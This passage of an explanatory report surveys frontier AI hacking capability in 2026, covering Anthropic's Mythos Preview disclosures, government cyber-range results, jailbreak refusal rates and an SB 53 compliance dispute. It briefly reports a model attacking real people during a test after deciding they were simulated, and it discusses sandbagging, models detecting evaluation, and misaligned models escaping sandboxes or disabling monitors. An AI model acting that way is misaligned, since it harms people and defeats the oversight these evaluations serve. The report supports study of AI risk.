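3. It sends the report privately to the software's maker, who prepares a patch.
4. It publishes the report once the patch is out or a deadline has passed.
5. Anyone can compute the hash of the published report and compare it with the earlier one.

In April Anthropic published 15 hashes for exploits of web browsers, Linux and a smartphone lock screen, among other things. It promised to release the report behind each hash within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw. If a released report matches its hash, Anthropic had that exact report when it published the hash.

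Before publication, a hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hashed files could be empty. After publication, other researchers can test whether the flaw is real, but the hash still doesn't show that a model found it, or how much help the model had. Fifteen hashes also couldn't support a claim to have found thousands of flaws.

A dishonest company could also commit to hundreds of guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's public ledger, which it added in May, makes this harder. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash from the ledger and labels any finding it withdraws. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

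The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the hashes. They come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. To prove when a hash appeared, an outsider would need an independent copy of the page from that time. The timing of the 15 hashes from April is better supported, because many people read that page when it came out.

Hashes are of no use to defenders, because a company that runs an affected product can't tell from them that it should prepare for a patch. Project Zero's trial announcements at least name the product and the deadline, whereas Anthropic's ledger hides the project's name until the deadline has passed.

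### Checking the claims from outside

Other researchers could at least test the published examples. The security company Aisle reproduced many of them with smaller, cheaper public models, according to Bruce Schneier and David Lie's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* in Schneier on Security. Australia's cyber agency accepted similar findings. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that the Australian agency warned that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of the Mythos discoveries, and that defenders could no longer assume attackers were many months behind.

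These results weaken the claim that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaws, but they don't show that a small model could have done all of the work. Aisle worked from examples that Anthropic had already described, while Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in large programs without being told whether there were any. A model that flags all code as flawed will also flag every known flaw. Schneier and Lie cite researchers who found that models able to detect nearly every real flaw also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. Anthropic also says that the exploits it published were the simplest it had.

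Mythos Preview had a clearer advantage in building exploits. Cloudflare tried the model on its own systems, and Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that other frontier models found some of the same flaws but couldn't turn them into working exploits. Mythos Preview could also combine several minor flaws into one serious attack.

Some people suspected that Anthropic's warnings were marketing. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) recalls a rumour to that effect in the US Congress, but takes no side and points out that nobody can prove or refute such a prediction of danger in advance. By June, Schneier was harsher than in the April essay. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and flatly denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding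 flaws.

The results show that Mythos Preview's capability was real, even if Anthropic also had a commercial motive for announcing it. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the result is hard to reconcile with Schneier's denial. AISI's tests also pointed to a real advance, and the HAWK attack in July was a new result that cryptographers could verify.

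The charge of exaggeration is stronger when it concerns the severity of the flaws. In April, Anthropic reported that human experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covered 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity.

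Software maintainers, who look after a program's code, were even more sceptical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed the ledger for the security company VulnCheck at the end of the summer. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard also showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. In November Anthropic lowered three other totals, mainly because many of its reports were duplicates.

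Garrity could find these problems because Anthropic had published the entries. In April, there had been almost nothing to check. A week after the launch, VulnCheck searched the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and found 40 credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly mentioned Glasswing.

### The case for telling more people

When a developer releases a model, thousands of people try it and soon discover where the developer has overstated or missed something. A limited release removes most of that scrutiny. The people who could have contradicted Anthropic about Mythos Preview were its partners, who depended on the company for access and had signed confidentiality terms.

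Schneier and Lie approved of the decision to withhold the model but thought the public had too little information to judge that decision. They especially wanted to know the model's false alarm rate. Anthropic had published how closely experts agreed with the model's severity ratings, which doesn't show how many reports they had to discard. If a model produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people have to sort through them, so an attacker without such people would gain less from the model.

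Anthropic has since reported that, by 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the model's 37,966 candidate findings, about a sixth, and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. That percentage includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic also reported that Cloudflare's team considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, while Computing reported Cloudflare's warning that the model still produced many false positives, especially in C and C++ programs. Both can be true, since human testers also make many mistakes.

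Schneier and Lie also worried about who had been left out. Language models tend to do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and Linux, and access went to the makers of that software. Factory control systems, medical devices and regional banking software resemble the training data less. An attacker who knows such a system well could supply the expertise the model lacks, while the system's defenders have no access to the model. Schneier and Lie therefore proposed giving access to academics and specialists in these fields, along with independent audits and a duty to publish overall performance figures.

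Wider access adds risk, because each new user could misuse the model or lose control of an account. Restricted access had already failed at least once, since techyes reports that somebody got into Mythos Preview without permission. Publishing performance figures is much less risky than widening access, and Anthropic could have published the false alarm rate in April without helping attackers.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. This partly answered the objection about neglected industries, although the company still chose which organisations received access.

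### What partners could tell others

Until mid-May, the partners could not freely share what they found. Gottheimer objected in a letter that his office reprinted in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had required partners to sign a non-disclosure agreement that prevented them from telling other organisations about critical vulnerabilities. A large hospital with access to Mythos Preview, for example, should be able to warn smaller hospitals that run similar software.

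Anthropic gave a different account. In *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, Babu (2026) reported that, according to a spokesperson, there had never been a specific non-disclosure agreement for Glasswing. The spokesperson said that the partners had asked for confidentiality because they were about to share sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them, and that Anthropic had written confidentiality into their contracts.

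Confidentiality makes sense for a flaw in a partner's own product, which the partner can patch before anyone else hears of it. It makes less sense for software that many organisations use, because even if the partner reports the flaw to the maker, the other users can't take precautions while they wait for the patch.

Under the new terms, partners could share findings, tools and advice with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press or the public, if they followed the usual responsible disclosure rules. Gottheimer's office presented this as a response to the letter, but the timing makes that doubtful. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* notes that Gottheimer released the letter on the day the change became public, and Anthropic had started telling partners about the change the week before. He may have pressed the company privately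 before then, and criticism of the terms was growing in any case.

The change allowed JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, to warn the many smaller banks that use some of the same software, but didn't require it to. Gottheimer asked OpenAI to permit the same kind of sharing in its own restricted programme.

### The effects of the warning

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large US banks to a meeting about Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). They wanted the banks to take precautions against this model and others like it. Given the timing, the officials had probably learned about the model from Anthropic's private discussions with the government rather than the public announcement.

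Anthropic also briefed the chief information officers of US federal agencies on 7 and 8 May and members of a House committee later that month (Washington Technology, *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*, 2026).

On 1 May the UK's National Cyber Security Centre publicly told organisations to expect a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that skilled people using AI were increasingly likely to find and exploit flaws on a large scale. Two weeks later the FCA, Britain's main financial regulator, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. The three bodies added no new rules, but they warned that firms which had neglected basic security would become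 more exposed, and told them to take active steps in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, checking suppliers and recovering from attacks.

Most of the people who received these warnings had no access to Mythos Preview, so any benefit to them came from disclosure alone. They learned that they should prepare to install patches faster, which they could do without knowing about any particular flaw. But nobody has measured whether the warned organisations now patch faster, and the British agencies were responding to AI progress in general as well as to this model.

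The patches from Glasswing partners owe more to access to the model than to its announcement. Mozilla needed the model to find its 271 flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company among the launch partners, disclosed 26 vulnerabilities in one day in May, compared with fewer than five in a typical month. In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. These companies could have found the same flaws if Anthropic had given them the model in secret.

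In one case, the announcement may have led organisations without access to Mythos Preview to patch flaws. Anthropic had advised everyone to start looking for flaws with models already on the market, and it reported in May that many organisations had done so. Customers of its new scanning product had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. However, Anthropic was selling the product, and some of those customers would have bought it without the announcement.

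The effect of withholding the model is the hardest to judge. It kept most attackers from using Mythos Preview, but no one can observe the attacks that would have followed an open release. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so by its own estimate the restriction could give defenders a head start of a year at most. Access to its models also changed that month, when the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two later models, and again in October, when the company started letting qualified security professionals apply for its most capable models in three tiers of access.

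Attackers also learned from the announcement that a model could turn a patch into an exploit for less than $2,000, and that even Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, found serious flaws almost everywhere Anthropic had looked. Defenders needed that information too, and Anthropic could hardly have given it to thousands of banks and agencies without attackers hearing of it.

### The queue for repairs

For open-source software, Anthropic searched for flaws itself and reported them privately to the maintainers. This was standard coordinated disclosure, though on an unusual scale, and it would have worked the same way without a public announcement. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list for open-source security, recorded the totals shown on Anthropic's dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

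| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. These figures somewhat overstate the problem because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, some decide that a reported flaw isn't worth fixing, and the most recent reports had only just arrived. The table also leaves out the partners' own products, which companies with paid staff can repair faster.

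Finding flaws is now easier than verifying and fixing them. After the model flags a possible flaw, somebody at Anthropic or an outside security firm has to reproduce it, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to understand the report and design, test and release a patch. Anthropic estimated in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

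Anthropic also sends some reports without any outside check, in some cases because a maintainer has asked for them. By November these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. Unchecked reports reach the maintainer sooner, but the maintainer then has to weed out the mistakes. Garrity recounts that Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Inflated severity ratings add to the work, because a maintainer who can handle only a few reports a week needs to know which ones to read first.

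AI can take over some of this work. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, and Anthropic said in June that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them. But in the trial by Mierczuk and colleagues, two frontier models seldom produced a complete fix, which suggests that people will have to keep checking the patches.

Delay also gives other people more time to find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them, so either other people had found them first or somebody had removed them by accident. Anthropic's collection of unpatched flaws is also a valuable target for thieves, like the government stockpiles that worried critics of the EU's reporting rules.

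The delays also make it harder to enforce Anthropic's disclosure deadline, which is 90 days, the same as Project Zero's. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. When Garrity examined the dashboard more than 90 days later, it showed 421 patches in total. Even after subtracting withdrawn reports and duplicates, hundreds of those flaws had probably passed the deadline without a known patch. Publishing them would expose people who use software that volunteers haven't had time to fix.

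## Published government tests of models' hacking ability

Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview came from its own testers and from partners that depended on the company for access. AISI, a government tester, published its own results for the model in April 2026, the month of the announcement. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, are more independent because they have no model to sell. They also give the same tests to models from rival developers, including Chinese models that anyone can download.

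### Puzzles and simulated networks

The simplest test of hacking ability is a puzzle called capture the flag. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a program or server with a deliberate weakness. A model that returns the right text shows that it exploited the weakness, so a computer can score the test. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels. The easiest suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually take a specialist with more than ten years' experience. No model could complete a puzzle at the hardest level before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level.

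*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives two reasons for AISI's move from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own cyber ranges. First, each puzzle tests one skill, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to break into one machine, search it for passwords, use those to reach the next machine, and keep going when something fails. Second, puzzles leave out the monitoring that a real intruder would have to avoid.

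### A 32-step attack

AISI has published more results for a range called The Last Ones than for any other. The range imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, and its designers planted a route through them. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking all of it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A run ends when the model has used 100 million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

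Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps, half of the attack, and never reached the end. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run cost about $85 at Anthropic's listed prices. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of its ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Withholding Mythos Preview could therefore keep the ability from attackers only while other developers' models lacked it or had working safeguards.

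The July figures in the table come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese open-weight models.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | None reported |
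| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 got only one step further than Opus 4.6 on average, but it completed the whole attack once. That matters to a defender because an attacker needs only one success and can pay for more attempts. At $85 a run, a model that succeeds one time in ten would cost about $850 for each network of this kind it took over.

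AISI also tested Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates industrial control systems. The model failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test didn't measure how it would do against the industrial equipment.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was a weak network, so AISI spent five months building a stronger one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research parts of the company each have a separate system of user accounts. The network also has automatic protection on its machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The designers planted no route through it. The model's only instruction was to obtain the hashed password of the chief administrator account in the research system.

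AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs it completed, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The Astra models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about how the network's services worked, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier ranges.

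GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and several headlines gave five hours as the time it needed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one.

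A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. They still had no login, but AISI treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold. It plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately in the next version. The testers had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September onwards.

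These faults make it hard to say how well GPT-6.2 Astra would do against a particular company. They don't explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

AISI and CAISI test closed models with their safeguards switched off, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. For an open-weight model the two are nearly the same, because anyone with the parameters can train it not to refuse. AISI's testers rarely needed to do that; when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, they asked again until it complied.

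CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026 and placed the model about eight months behind the best US models. DeepSeek had reported that it was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two evaluations used different tests. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results and included some tests that had never been public.

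To turn many tests into one number, CAISI used a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, chosen so that the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

comes as close as possible to the observed pattern of successes and failures, where p is the model's chance of solving the task. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI then stretched the scale so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

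The eight-month figure is a weak guide to hacking ability because CAISI averaged over five subjects, including mathematics and natural science, and hacking counted for a fifth of the total. The hacking score came from one set of 285 capture-the-flag puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them, Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32%, which CAISI estimated from a sample of the puzzles.

AISI's July comparison, which covered only hacking, matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed most like it and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, was four months behind on puzzles and nearly seven on The Last Ones. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full run of The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek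 V4 Pro didn't get as far as older closed models.

AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders. If a closed model can do something today, defenders should expect a model without effective safeguards to do it some months later. AISI warned that the gap might not hold for the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3, released in July, provided mixed evidence. On The Last Ones, it slightly outperformed Opus 4.6, which was five months older, consistent with the earlier gap. But on a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, it never produced an exploit that ran the attacker's own program. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

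The timing of these publications limited what anyone could do with them. People could already download DeepSeek V4 Pro when CAISI published its evaluation. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July, a week after the developer, Moonshot AI, had launched the model as an online service and four days before it was due to release the parameters. According to the assessment, Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot could still have delayed the release, but neither government had asked it to in the assessment, and four days is very little time for a hospital or a water company to improve its defences. After a release, nobody can recall the copies or see who is running them. The publications are then still useful for estimating how capable the next downloadable model will be and roughly when it will arrive.

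Defenders can use these models too, as Madhavapeddy did for the OCaml repair.

### From test results to public warnings

In its April post, AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to what, and keep full logs, and referred them to a government scheme for basic security. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." AISI writes that the April jump in measured ability prompted such international warnings, so the tests appear to have influenced what governments told the public.

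The Zero Energy results led to a warning the same day, 1 December, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the range's design. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), its practical advice was to make fewer systems reachable from the internet and to install patches within hours.

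Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI and the British government therefore knew the results before everyone else. OpenAI published the system card on 17 November, and the public saw AISI's results two weeks later. During those two weeks, defenders who had not closely read the system card relied on OpenAI's safeguards without knowing how much depended on them.

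Some evidence suggests that organisations acted on the earlier warnings. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates in the months after the Five Eyes statement. By November some large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. But the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed the faster finding and fixing of flaws to AI itself, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Companies that were using AI to search their own code would have found many of these flaws without a government warning.

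In a clearer case, AISI's own staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of the institute's research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems. The institute knew the test results better than anyone and had ready access to the models and specialists, which most organisations don't.

The evidence about organisations that only had the public advice is less encouraging. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed this largely to hacking software that runs AI agents, combined with cheap open models and illegal resale of access to closed ones. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new. The victims had failed at basic security, seven months after AISI had told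 everybody to attend to it. But victims are an unrepresentative group, because an organisation that took the advice and avoided an attack would not appear in the NCSC's reports.

Part of the difficulty is that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued this in September and expected AI-assisted attacks to grow while defenders tried to catch up through automation.

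### Why a score can mislead

Some of the faults in these tests make a model look less capable than it is. The most common is a low token limit. When AISI compares puzzle scores over several years, it allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt, compared with 100 million on The Last Ones. Even with 100 million, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI expects that it would have got further with more tokens, and an attacker who wants to get into a particular bank has no reason to stop at that limit.

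Estimates of the trend also depend on the budget, and those given here assume the limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI measures the length of the tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, in hours of a human expert's time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth each year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded that projection too.

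The software around a model can matter as much as the model. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models try to break into a live company network, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. When the firm gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness, a program that helps a model carry out an attack, that model matched the leader, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than four to seven months.

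Other faults in the tests make a model look more capable. No security team watched Zero Energy or The Last Ones, and the tests didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. A real intruder who sets off that many alarms may lose access within minutes. Zero Energy did have automatic protection on its machines, but the result doesn't show whether a model could stay hidden from people looking for it. Real companies are also larger than the ranges and use cloud services, which gives an attacker more ways in but also more to work through.

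Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, says in *FrontierCyber* that many puzzles also use flaws whose causes and patches are already public, so a model may partly remember the answer. Its alternative is to give the model current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaw, and a goal that testers can verify.

Some tests have become too easy for new models. Mythos Preview completed every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking puzzles, according to Frontier Model Forum's *the ai security landscape*. A test on which every new model gets full marks can't show which one is more dangerous or by how much. The Last Ones is close to having this problem, and Zero Energy had it for the Astra models on first use, though AISI had expected the test to remain useful for much longer. The Astra models' perfect record on Zero Energy, against GPT-5.6 Sol's zero, makes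 the difference between them look absolute. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more detailed picture, because its tasks vary in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% of the medium ones, against 15%.

A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 more aware of its situation than the company's other recent models. Anthropic's system card comes closer to measuring whether such awareness changes behaviour, which it doesn't necessarily do. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and in 43% of audit transcripts the readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that the card doesn't say how the choices changed,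 or by how much.

The effect on hacking tests could go either way. A model that wanted to seem harmless could fail on purpose and score too low. A model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack more readily than it would in real use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model attacked real people during an AISI test after reasoning that they were simulated. These possibilities cast little doubt on the Zero Energy result, because suspecting a test doesn't enable a model to break into a network, but they matter more for low scores.

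### Developers' own figures

System cards report some of the same things as the government tests, but the developer chooses what to include. The two have sometimes agreed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. One of the criteria is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported the rating. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to add safeguards, although critics suspected Anthropic of doing so with Mythos Preview. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro were more flattering than the government's, but DeepSeek was advertising the model's general ability, not admitting to a risk.

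Mythos Preview's near-perfect scores in Anthropic's system card didn't show how far its abilities exceeded what the existing tests could measure. AISI's cyber range was more useful to a defender because it showed that the model could finish an attack that Opus 4.6 only half completed.

Outsiders have the most trouble checking the safeguards. In one passage of the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI bases its confidence in them on offline tests, jailbreak testing and automated attacks by its own systems, but gives no success rate. OpenAI's *path to astra* does report that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of jailbreak attempts for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

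That is a large improvement, but the protection it gives depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher for a skilled attacker with a method that isn't in OpenAI's set. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell without access to the set or the filters. The government range tests don't measure this protection, because AISI ran them with the safeguards off.

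### When a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The simplest kind for an AI model is an inability case, which holds that the model couldn't do serious harm even if someone tried to make it. For hacking it might run as follows:

1. The harm to rule out is that an unskilled person uses the model to take over a company's network.
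2. Anyone who can do that can also take over a small simulated network with no defenders and a planted route.
3. Skilled testers switched off the safeguards and gave the model good tools, a large budget and many attempts, and it still failed on the simulated network.
4. Therefore the model can't take over the real one.

The unrealistically easy range strengthens this argument, because a model that can't get through an undefended network is unlikely to get through a defended one. The third step is the weak point, since testers may not have tried hard enough. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Failure in a small number of attempts is also weak evidence of inability. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail every attempt in about one in 20 tests of ten attempts each, and an attacker can make far more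 than ten attempts.

Once a model succeeds, the third step is false and the argument fails, even if nobody has shown that the model can successfully attack a well-defended company. Until April 2026, a developer could have cited The Last Ones in an inability case for any model. A developer can switch to a harder test, as AISI did, but the Astra models solved that one the first time.

The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will keep people from using the ability. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra depends on this argument. The public version refuses more requests, and only security professionals whom the company has approved and continues to monitor get a version with fewer refusals. Range scores can't support this argument, because it depends on how well the filters resist attack. A single new jailbreak can undermine it after release, even though the jailbreak doesn't make the model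 more capable.

The maker of an open-weight model can't rely on safeguards that users can remove. Moonshot could still have argued that Kimi K3 was unable to produce browser exploits, since the model scored 0 out of 41, but it couldn't have argued the same about attacks on small, weakly defended networks, because the model had taken one over. For those attacks, Moonshot could only have argued that the model gave attackers little they didn't already have. The NCSC's November post gives that argument some support, since it found that the tools AI agents were using gave a typical attacker no new capability. But it also reported that the agents had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which can hurt an organisation with old, unpatched flaws more than a new technique would.

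## GPT-5.3-Codex: holding a company to its published safety rules

Outsiders can seldom test a developer's safeguards themselves, but they can check whether the developer did what it promised by comparing its safety framework with the system card for each new model. If the card lists a dangerous ability but not the protection the framework requires for it, anyone can point out the gap.

A California law, SB 53, turned these promises into legal duties in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not make misleading statements about whether they comply with their framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can be fined up to $1 million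 each time it violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

The first public accusation under these rules came within weeks. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026.

### The rating and the complaint

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is rated High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gave the model a High rating as a precaution, OpenAI's first in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had crossed the warning thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

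Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against theft of the model, misuse by customers, and misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer doesn't want, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Misalignment is more dangerous in a model that is skilled at hacking, because the model might break out of the restricted environment where the company runs it or disable the software that monitors it.

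The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. On 10 February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and the company's reply. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the Midas Project had misread it.

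The disputed clause requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses a model inside the company on a large scale.

| | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | When a model is High in cybersecurity | When a model is High in cybersecurity and also capable of long-range autonomy |
| Whether it applied to GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes, because OpenAI rated the model High | No, because the model had not shown long-range autonomy |
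| Conclusion | OpenAI broke its framework | OpenAI followed its framework |

### Which reading fits the text

The clause is in a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. The words OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", are in the risk column, where they describe how a model that can get past OpenAI's controls might become dangerous. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI argues that a safeguard is needed only where the risk it addresses exists. That would be a sensible rule, but the safeguards column doesn't state it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous.

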